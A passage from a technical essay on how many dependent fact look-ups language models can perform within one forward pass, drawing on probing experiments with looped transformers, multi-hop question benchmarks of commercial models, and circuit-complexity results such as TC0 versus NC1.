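### Replacing an entity partway through a chain

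Massoli and colleagues ran the six-loop model on ten-hop chains to test whether it used the entities it represented. At the start of each loop, they measured how far along the chain the probes could confidently read every entity. This was usually up to the first bridge entity at the start of loop 2, the third at loop 3, the fifth or sixth at loop 4, and the eighth at loop 5.

They then replaced part of the hidden state at that entity's position with the same part from another chain, which had a different starting point but the same remaining relations. This part consisted of the 199 dimensions, out of 768, that the probe used to distinguish entities. The model gave the other chain's answer in 79 to 97 percent of cases when the replacement was made at loops 2 to 5, compared with 10 to 21 percent for changes of the same size in random directions.

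The change moved along the chain. After one more loop, the next two entities matched the other chain in 81 to 98 percent of cases and the third in 31 to 71 percent, while the fourth was almost unaffected. When the replacement was made in loops 1 to 4, the new answer almost never appeared before the end of loop 5. So the model had to work through the remaining hops to reach the new answer, which the inserted state didn't already contain.

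As a control, Massoli and colleagues inserted the same entity, taken from a chain that had reached it through different relations. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases. Later hops therefore depended on which entity the model had reached and hardly at all on how it had got there. This supports the input premise of the "too late" argument more strongly than the swap of Texas for California in Claude does, because the evidence covers thousands of cases and includes a same-entity control. However, it all comes from one small model trained only on such chains.

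### Unlooped models of the same depth

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared looped and unlooped models on a task with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt listed the connections of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model had to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. The looped model ran a four-layer block eight times, while the unlooped model had 32 separate layers and about eight times as many parameters.

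The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the higher of two learning rates, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the unlooped model in none. At the lower rate, the unlooped model learned it in four of five runs. The unlooped model can therefore solve the task, but it is harder to train. The table shows the layer at which each node first became decodable on a four-step question, in one successful run of each model.

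| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers looped eight times | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 32 separate layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 32 separate layers, also trained to answer at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The four steps become readable in the same order in all three models, but at very different layers. In the ordinary unlooped model, all four became readable within five layers near the top. Also training it to answer at lower layers spread the steps over more layers. In another unlooped run, the answer became readable at layer 31, one layer before the third node, so the order also has exceptions.

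Massoli and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained models on single facts about invented people, such as a person's employer or city of birth. They measured the readable information at each depth in bits. With $H_0$ as the number of bits needed to pick out one of the possible values, and $CE(t)$ as the remaining prediction error after loop or layer $t$, this is

$$M(t) = H_0 - CE(t)$$

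Looped models reached half of their final score at 23 to 65 percent of their effective depth. Unlooped models with the same number of layers and the same width reached that point at 81 to 88 percent. Narrower unlooped models, with about as many parameters as the looped ones, reached it at 93 to 99 percent.

Part of this difference may come from how the models represent information. In a looped model, the layers that prepare the final output also run in every earlier loop, so they may put facts into a readable form sooner. An unlooped model may not do this until its last few layers.

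### When a fact becomes readable depends on training

The single-fact models were trained to answer after the last loop. With eight loops, they reached 95 percent of their final score after 3.9 loops when they had learned about 20,000 people, 5.5 loops for 50,000 and 6.7 for 100,000. With four loops, they reached 95 percent after 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 loops, and their final scores were nearly identical to those with eight. Doubling the number of loops available therefore almost doubled the number needed for recall.

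Massoli and colleagues then trained eight models to give the answer after every loop. In all eight, about 8.9 bits of information were readable after the first loop, within 0.02 bits of the final score. The matching models trained only on the last loop needed between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to reach 95 percent of their final score. The comparison is imperfect because the new models also had a separate normalization step for reading each loop, and each setting had only one run, but the effect was large and appeared every time.

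This undermines the idea that a stage has a natural depth. When Lennon first appears in a model at layer 12, that may be because training required the fact by then, rather than because recalling it takes that much processing. A different training method might move the first hop to an earlier layer and leave more layers for the second. However, these experiments tested only single facts. A chain of look-ups can't be squeezed into fewer layers in the same way unless the model finds a shortcut, because each look-up needs the result of the one before.

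### Moving a later loop's question into an earlier loop

Ouro is a family of looped language models pretrained on general text. Its weights are public, so researchers can intervene on individual loops. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. Each prompt described who had which box and what color was in each box, and ended with a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the box is the bridge entity.

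After one loop, both models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but only 58 and 65 percent of the two-hop ones. After three loops, their two-hop accuracy rose to 94 and 99.5 percent. The extra loops mainly helped the models combine the facts.

To find out what the later loops contributed, Mu and Wang took the attention queries at the last position in loop 3 and inserted them at the same layers in loop 1. A position's query is a vector that determines which other positions it takes information from. Among the questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3, inserting these queries corrected 90 percent in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 24 and 21 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four colors.

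For these questions, the first loop already had the weights for the second look-up and lacked only the right query. The experiment is also better controlled than Biran and colleagues' back-patching, because Mu and Wang fixed one intervention in advance instead of searching hundreds of layer pairs for each question. However, the experiment inserts a separate query at every layer, so it doesn't show that a single representation of the box would be enough.

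The inserted queries mostly carried information about where to look. Mu and Wang took queries from a prompt in which Bob had a different box and inserted them into the original prompt. The models most often named the color the original prompt gave for that other box, in 45 and 48 percent of cases. They repeated the other prompt's answer in only 13 and 8 percent. Many of the remaining answers matched the position of a line in the prompt instead of a particular box.

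The effect was much weaker for questions based on Wikipedia passages. In the larger model, the right queries corrected 34 percent of the failures, while queries from other questions corrected 19 percent. In the smaller model, the difference was negligible. Both experiments put the facts in the prompt, so neither shows how Ouro chains facts stored in its weights.

### Why the loops work in sequence

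In some looped models, training favors working in sequence even though the task doesn't require it. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ways to rearrange a few objects and asked for the combined result after each one. As with family relations, neighboring rearrangements can be combined in pairs, so a list of 32 needs only five rounds. According to earlier work they cite, ordinary transformers learn parallel methods like this.

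The looped models worked through the list from start to end. For rearrangements of four objects, a model trained with as many loops as items solved one more position per loop. A model trained with half as many loops solved two more per loop, and one trained with a quarter as many solved four more. The number of loops used in training therefore set the speed, and sharing weights between loops seems to have favored working in sequence. The task didn't require working in sequence, because a faster parallel method existed.

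Sesodia and colleagues found a similar preference. On their 16-node cycle, a model can reach the node twelve steps ahead by going four steps back. In the one run they tested, the model went forward. They could read all twelve nodes from its hidden states, but could barely read the nodes on the shorter route. The number of steps per loop also depended on how many loops the model had. With 16 loops for eight steps, two of three runs took about one step per loop, but with four loops, the models took several steps per loop.

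In the third of those 16-loop runs, the model answered 99 percent of the eight-step questions correctly, although the probes could never decode nodes 2 to 7. The model may have used another method, or represented the nodes in a form that the probes couldn't read. Running extra internal steps also doesn't guarantee a step-by-step search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared three ways of adding such steps on graph problems, and only one led to a clear step-by-step search.

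Chains of stored facts are a better test of what it takes for one hop to depend on another, because without a shortcut the model can't look up a fact about an entity it hasn't yet identified. In Massoli and colleagues' model, the same four layers found the first bridge entity in one loop and the eighth a few loops later, and replacing an entity changed the ones that followed it. The hops can therefore happen in order without each having its own weights. An ordinary transformer needs higher layers for the second hop because only those layers run later, but a looped transformer can reuse the first hop's layers in a later step.

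## How many hops large models manage without writing steps

Researchers outside the companies can't read the hidden states of most commercial models or run their layers in a different order. They can only tell a model to answer immediately and count how often it is right. If a model reliably answers a question that chains four facts, and no shortcut leads to the answer, then one forward pass is deep enough for that chain. A failure is harder to interpret, because the pass may be too shallow, but the model may also have learned one of the facts poorly or represent a bridge entity in a form that the next look-up can't use.

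### Excluding shortcuts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues returned to two-hop questions with a stricter test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, but a model whose training data often mentions "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together could name the right country without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training data, and questions whose answers models could guess from part of the prompt.

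A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly among those for which it knows both facts, which is one minus the compositionality gap. The best models scored about 80 percent when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5 percent when it was a year.

Depth alone can't explain this spread, because a model has the same number of layers for both kinds of question. Depth could still contribute if models identify years at higher layers than countries, or store facts about years at lower layers. But Yang and colleagues also found that models more often formed a representation of the bridge entity on the kinds of question they answered well. On the other kinds, the first hop may often have failed altogether, rather than succeeding too late for the second hop.

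### Two, three and four hops

Later models can use numbers as bridge entities much more often. In one set of test questions, built from facts that models generally know, almost all the bridge entities are numbers. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to find the atomic number, add it to 1900 and recall that year's winner. Each type of question has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The set also leaves out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

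The table gives the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with and without filler tokens after the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures may contain some error because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came with it, but a few answers may have followed reasoning that the service didn't return.

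Errors that build up with each hop would explain part of the decline. A two-hop question has one junction, where the result of one look-up feeds the next, and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini handled each junction correctly 60 percent of the time, it would answer 36 percent of the three-hop questions, close to its actual 34 percent. At that rate it would also answer about 22 percent of the four-hop questions, but its actual score was well below that.

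We would expect a sudden drop at four hops if the model ran out of usable layers, and I count this drop as the best sign of a depth limit in these results. It isn't conclusive, because the four-hop questions combine different facts from the shorter ones. For Opus 4, the rule predicts only 3 percent accuracy on four hops, which is too low to distinguish from guessing.

Scores depend heavily on which facts the questions use. On a subset of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a generally stronger model isn't always better at chaining facts.

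### Adding two facts and chaining them

A model might do badly on these questions because it struggles to use any two stored facts at once. Sums can test this explanation. In "What is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died?", neither look-up depends on the other, so the model can do both in parallel and then add the results. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got this question right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Gemini scored 89.0 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent.

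In a harder set of questions, the answer was the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini's accuracy fell to 36.0 percent and Opus 4.5's to 7.3 percent. Both models can surely recall the atomic numbers of most elements, so the extra fact is easy. Accuracy fell so much because the model can't start looking up the element until it has the sum.

Wang, Yue and colleagues found the same contrast in their small models, which learned to compare two unpracticed facts but not to chain them. The harder set excluded atomic numbers from the facts to be added, so the two sets differ in slightly more than the last step. This extra difference is unlikely to explain a drop of 53 to 78 points.

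The contrast supports the view that dependent look-ups are the hard part, but it doesn't show whether the sum arrives too late or in the wrong form.

### What the gain from filler tokens implies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that extra tokens add almost no serial depth to a standard transformer. Yet filler tokens raised Gemini's accuracy on two-hop questions by 14 percentage points.

Without filler, Gemini got 54 percent of the two-hop questions wrong. The net gain of 14 points means filler corrected at least a quarter of those errors. For Opus 4, it corrected at least a sixth. If both models are standard transformers, they already had enough layers to answer the corrected questions, so the strict claim that the model had run out of layers is false for those questions.

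The gain is still consistent with a weaker claim, that the bridge entity arrives late and the remaining layers can retrieve the second fact only weakly. If so, 300 extra positions would allow 300 weak retrievals in parallel, which the last position could combine. The gain therefore shows that a solution existed within the same depth, but not whether a deeper model would have needed the filler.

This filler could also have helped by letting a model do the second look-up before the first, or alongside it. The bridge entities in these questions are mostly numbers below 300, and the filler includes all of them. At the token "37", a model could retrieve the Nobel laureate of 1937 in its lower layers, before it has found the atomic number of rubidium. It could do the same at every other number, then select the right laureate once it has found the atomic number.

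That can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the question several times helped about as much, and the repeated text doesn't list the candidates. Looking up all the candidates in advance could still get around the "too late" argument, whose input premise requires the second look-up to wait for the bridge entity. An easy test would be to use words instead of numbers as filler. If the gain shrank on questions with numerical bridge entities but not on others, that would be good evidence that the model looks up all the candidates in advance.

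The effect of filler also varies widely from question to question. One task was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 20 percent of the time without filler and 80 percent with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts each.

### When the prompt contains the facts

Opus 4.5 answers four-hop questions much better when the prompt supplies the facts than when the model has to recall them. When the prompt included a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel laureates, and repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. With stored facts, it was near chance on four hops. This is evidence against the number of layers setting a fixed limit on the number of hops, since such a limit shouldn't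 depend on where the facts come from.

One forward pass of Opus 4.5 is therefore deep enough for four linked look-ups of some kind. Matching a string in a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights, and attention can do it at almost any layer. A model can also combine tables before it needs them, such as by attaching a state's motto to the row that gives the state's number, so that four hops take fewer than four rounds of look-up. When the facts are stored in its weights, the model has no rows to combine in advance. The result fits the "too late" argument's premise that the trouble comes from where the facts are stored, not from the total number of layers.

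But models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. The two-hop task in *Physics of Language Models* is only seven sentences long. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Even the standard transformers with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained on a trillion tokens, got only about 50 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three years.

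A model would score 50 percent if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest, or if it could only rule out one of the three years. The advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Without the unrelated text, all the models in the study answered at least 99 percent of the corresponding one-step questions correctly.

The 32-layer models had enough layers to chain facts but hadn't learned to use them that way. Much shallower models can learn to do it. *Physics of Language Models* cites earlier experiments on synthetic data in which models had at most 12 layers. A transformer with added connections between neighboring tokens quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on a multi-hop retrieval task when its training data contained many chains of facts. The study recommends adding simple two-hop examples to training data from early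 on.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Soon afterwards, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and used them to compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so neither model is likely to have seen them in training. Both models had to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Each model received every prompt at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

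The most useful questions form a series. They all involve a capital whose international airport is named after an inventor, and they ask which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in that inventor's surname. Each question identifies the capital less directly than the one before.

| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
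| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Each version adds one step at the start of the chain and leaves the later steps unchanged, so Astra's declining accuracy can't come from the later facts being harder. With 50 samples, the drop from 70 to 62 percent is too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two drops are large enough.

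The last one is the most interesting. Having to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm cut accuracy by two thirds, even though the fact is very well known. An easy extra step should have this effect if the chain already used nearly all the available layers, because it would push every later step into slightly higher layers. But Einstein is also strongly associated with Zurich, Bern and Princeton, and confusing Ulm with one of those cities could lead to the wrong river. Replacing Einstein with someone born in Ulm who isn't strongly associated with other cities would help separate these explanations.

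Each percentage comes from asking one question many times. A model does nearly the same calculation each time it reads the same prompt, and the answers vary mostly because the output token is chosen at random. So 62 percent means that Astra gave the right element a probability of about 62 percent. If the last look-up had received nothing usable, the right element should have been little more probable than any other. Astra's results look more like the effect of a signal that weakens as the chain gets longer.

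The number of steps alone isn't enough to predict Astra's accuracy. Another question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was always right and Sol never was. A longer version replaced "sake" with the national drink of a country identified only by its flag. Astra was still always right, while Sol was right once in 20 attempts. Astra may have done just as well on the longer version because "grain" and "brew" already suggest rice, which would let it skip identifying the country and the drink.

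Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The limit depends on the kind of hop. On a separate test of chained look-ups with up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the older GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent correctly.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's depth

Subramani suggests that looping may explain the improvement, because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Kohli and colleagues and Zili Zhang and colleagues found the same benefit in small models with shared weights. But OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture.

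The technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and doesn't mention looping. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't mention it either, and the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no architectural details.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) comes closest to confirming that OpenAI uses a looped architecture. According to the article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the coverage and said the company had limited how far it uses the looped architecture. That implies some looping, but it is a journalist's paraphrase.

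*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's statement on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This means they could be anywhere from half to twice as deep as GPT-4, though people sometimes repeat it as "at most twice as deep". If the statement also covers Sol, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol.

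It doesn't establish looping either. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description. He attributes most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data. Subramani replies to explanations of this general kind that greater intelligence isn't a mechanism, and that something specific must let the model retrieve more facts in sequence. Better training could be the specific cause. In the small models of Wang, Yue and colleagues and of Zili Zhang and colleagues, training changed which facts a model could chain without changing its depth.

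### More steps from about the same depth

Astra's advantage is also large on arithmetic, which requires no fact retrieval. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test using short programs, in which each line changes one of several variables using values from earlier lines. A model's score is the number of steps at which it still gets half the programs right without writing out any steps. Astra's score was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

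Some of this came from shortcuts: on long programs with only one variable, Astra could sometimes predict the final value without carrying out every step. The test's author therefore wrote new versions that make such predictions much harder, using only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

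If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 but handles seven times as many steps, total depth can't be what limited GPT-4, unless shortcuts explain most of the difference. GPT-4 was more likely limited by how much of its depth it could use. Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of several ordinary models contributed little to multi-step calculations. Looping, which runs the same layers again, could make the later part of the computation more useful, and so could training that rewards a model for answering hard questions immediately.

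More layers might still explain much of the gap between Astra and Sol. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long a math competition problem takes people when a model can solve half of such problems without written steps. Its result, given in the system card, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, though it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open-weight models that this time doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, and

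$$1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$$

so Astra would need about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol, which Pachocki's statement allows. The estimate is rough, because models with more layers usually also have more parameters and more training, and repeating old layers may help less than adding new ones.

It is also unclear what "depth" covers. A transformer's attention reads stored information about earlier tokens from the KV cache. In some looped models, different loops share space in this cache. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so at the next token, the first loop reads what the sixth loop stored at the previous token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that serial depth then grows with every token, including meaningless ones.

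There is no evidence that Astra works this way. If it did, describing its depth as within twice GPT-4's would be misleading, and the benefit Astra gets from filler tokens would have to be interpreted differently. Counting to 500 raised its accuracy on competition math by about 12 points from 77 percent, and counting to 1,000 brought no further gain. That improvement has to come from extra width in a standard transformer, but it could come from extra depth in a model with a shared cache.

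To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would have to compare the same model's performance at different numbers of loops. Mu and Wang did this with Ouro, but they put the facts in the prompt. Testing such a model on Subramani's airport questions after each loop would show whether another pass through the same layers lets the model link more stored facts.

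## What the theory of fixed-depth circuits proves

In its broadest form, the claim that the order is required covers every network of a given depth, so only a proof could establish it. Most of the relevant proofs come from circuit complexity, a field of computer science that studies how many operations a calculation takes and how many of them must be done one after another.

### Circuits and depth

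A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate reads bits from the input or from other gates and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence.

Suppose a circuit has to determine whether an odd number of eight bits are 1. If its gates have two inputs each, it can compare the bits in four pairs, combine the four results in two pairs, and then combine the last two. That takes three rounds, each a few gates deep. Sixteen bits take four rounds, and every further doubling adds one. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of input bits. Polynomial size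 means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits.

TC0 circuits also have polynomial size, but their gates can have any number of inputs, and their depth must stay constant as the input grows. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With some of its inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test for any threshold, such as "at least three". To solve the odd-number problem, one row of gates tests for at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The next gates combine neighboring tests to find the exact count, and a final OR gate outputs 1 if that count is odd. Longer inputs require more gates, but the depth stays the same.

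A circuit of two-input gates can compute a majority gate's output in logarithmic depth, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists conjecture that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the serial depth of a neural network in similar terms. For a network with $S$ parameters that computes the function $f$,

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

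where $C$ runs over all circuits that compute $f$ with a size polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths from input to output. Because of the minimum, depth is a property of the function and not of the network that happens to compute it. A network can go through two stages in order even if a shallower circuit could merge them.

### Why a transformer is a shallow circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume log precision, which means that for a prompt of $n$ tokens, the vector at each position holds at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. A vector of this size can store the index of any position in the prompt, but not a copy of a long prompt.

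The proof turns each layer into a circuit:

1. Any calculation at a single position depends on only $c \log_2 n$ bits, which have $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values. A table with one row per value therefore has polynomial size. With ten bits, for example, it has 1,024 rows. A circuit of depth 3 can look up the right row, using NOT gates, one AND gate per row and one OR gate per output bit.
2. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, so a somewhat larger table of the same kind can supply it.
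3. Attention then adds up contributions from all $n$ positions. Threshold gates can do this in a fixed depth $d_\oplus$, if they round the sum as real computers do.

For a transformer with $L$ layers, the whole circuit has depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L$$

This formula doesn't include the length of the prompt, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one simple program can generate the circuits for all prompt lengths, so the result doesn't rely on building different answers into each circuit.

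The limits that circuit theory proves for fixed-depth transformers are asymptotic. If a problem lies outside TC0, a transformer of fixed depth must fail on some sufficiently long inputs, but it may solve short ones easily.

### Chains of rearrangements

To apply this to hops, we need a multi-hop task that probably lies outside TC0. Yao and colleagues describe one with only five entities, in which every relation rearranges the entities. Let the relation $r$ lead from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leave 4 and 5 in place. Let $s$ lead from 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3, and leave 1 and 2 in place. Starting from 2, $r$ followed by $s$ leads to 4, but $s$ followed by $r$ leads to 3.

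Long chains of such relations are NC1-hard, which means that a simple translation can turn any problem in NC1 into one of them. The translation goes back to David Barrington's work in the 1980s. To compute "A and B", it uses the four-hop chain $r$, $s$, undo $r$, undo $s$. The chain leaves out both steps involving $r$ if bit A is 0, and both involving $s$ if bit B is 0.

| A | B | Path from entity 2 | End |
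|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 → 3 → 4 → 4 → 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 → 3 → 3 → 2 → 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 → 2 → 2 → 2 → 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 → 2 → 2 | 2 |

The chain ends at 3 only if both bits are 1, so it works as an AND gate. When both bits are 1, the chain moves 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 2. This is a cycle of three entities, like $r$ and $s$, so after relabeling, the whole chain can serve as one step of the next gate. Each level of gates makes the chain at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a chain of at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ hops, which is polynomial in $n$.

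If a transformer of fixed depth could answer such chains at every length, it could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, longer chains eventually require more layers. Yao and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't establish how quickly the number of layers must grow.

A model that must fail on some inputs may still fail rarely. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks on which every fixed-depth model must get at least some inputs wrong from tasks on which no such model can do better than guessing once the inputs are long enough. The paper puts random chains of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects in the second group. Guessing on this task is right one time in 60. This classification can be correct only if TC0 and NC1 differ, because otherwise some fixed-depth circuit would solve every chain.

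In experiments, small transformers that wrote down the running result solved chains of every length tested, from 8 to 128 steps. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew, though models with more layers stayed accurate on longer chains.

### Whether the two classes differ

AI systems have recently settled several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so older statements that it is unknown whether TC0 equals NC1 are no longer reliable. On November 25, 2026, Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote about three of the new results: proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, of VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP), and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, 9/4. The last includes a lower bound, which shows that no faster method exists, and Aaronson had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove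 than P ≠ NP. None of the three results separates TC0 from NC1.

That separation still appears to be open as of early December 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described super-polynomial lower bounds for TC0 as "a central open problem". In November, *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) gave separate logical characterizations of the functions that the two kinds of circuit can compute, which suggests that no one had shown the classes to be equal.

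A proof of the separation would make the result about rearrangements unconditional. It might not show how many layers a chain of a given length needs, and it would not affect two-hop questions, because a fixed-depth circuit can compose two rearrangements.

### Eight hops in three rounds

Even if longer chains need more layers, they may not need one layer per hop, and the hops may not have to be followed in order. Suppose eight hops lead from A to I through B, C, D, E, F, G and H. A system with access to all eight facts at once can join neighboring hops into longer ones.

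| Round | Links available after the round |
|---|---|
| Start | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
| 1 | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| 2 | A→E, E→I |
| 3 | A→I |

The link from G to I forms in round 1, when the path from A has reached only C. So the system takes the eighth hop before it has established that the path from A passes through H. It still needs more than one round, because joining links in pairs at most doubles their length each time. The task therefore requires depth, but the system doesn't have to take the hops in order.

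Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can use this method. In their task, each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a". The previous "a" has a "b" after it, so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one has a "c" after it, so two hops give "c".

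For $k$ hops, they constructed a transformer with

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It has one attention head per layer, and its width doesn't grow with the prompt. Eight hops take five layers and sixteen take six. They also showed that a transformer of limited width can't do much better when $k$ grows along with the length of the prompt. That lower bound depends on another unproved conjecture, about how many rounds of communication a network of computers needs to tell one large ring from two smaller ones.

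Training can find this method. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for about four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen. The trained models' attention patterns closely matched the method's intermediate results.

Some architectures cannot do this. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network needs at least $k$ layers, unless the summary is large relative to the length of the text. A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps likewise needs at least $k$ extra tokens, unless it is very wide. The number of successive steps required for the same hops therefore depends on the architecture.

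### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, depth is constant and the prompt can be as long as we like. Three years later, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how long an input a given number of layers can handle. They showed that a looped transformer can process chains of rearrangements of any length by running a block of eight layers about $\log_2 n$ times. If every layer can have its own weights,

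$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough for $n$ steps, where these brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers suffice for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper gives somewhat higher limits, 107 and about 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.

They then trained ordinary transformers on random chains of the 60 even rearrangements. For each design, they recorded the longest chain on which the best of several runs was at least 95 percent accurate. With the width fixed at 512, doubling the length of the chain required about 4.8 more layers. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven steps to the chain. Both fits are close, but the one for width is based on only four sizes.

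A related construction solves graph connectivity, the problem of determining whether any path leads from one point of a network to another. It first finds all paths of length one, then those of length up to two, four, eight and so on. With 32 layers, it can handle networks of up to 128 points. It also needs a lot of width, because it adds $n^3$ filler tokens to the prompt for a network of $n$ points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

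With only two hops, few layers can be saved, but the order of the hops can still change when the facts are in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. *Imagine* is by John Lennon. Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" At "John Lennon" in the second sentence, a lower layer can already retrieve Ono from the first sentence and link her to the song. At the question's position, the model then only needs to find the song. It therefore looks up the spouse before it has looked up the performer at that position.

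If both facts are stored in the weights, the prompt contains no such sentence to update. To get the same advantage, the model has to either store the combined fact or look up the spouses of many possible performers in advance.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

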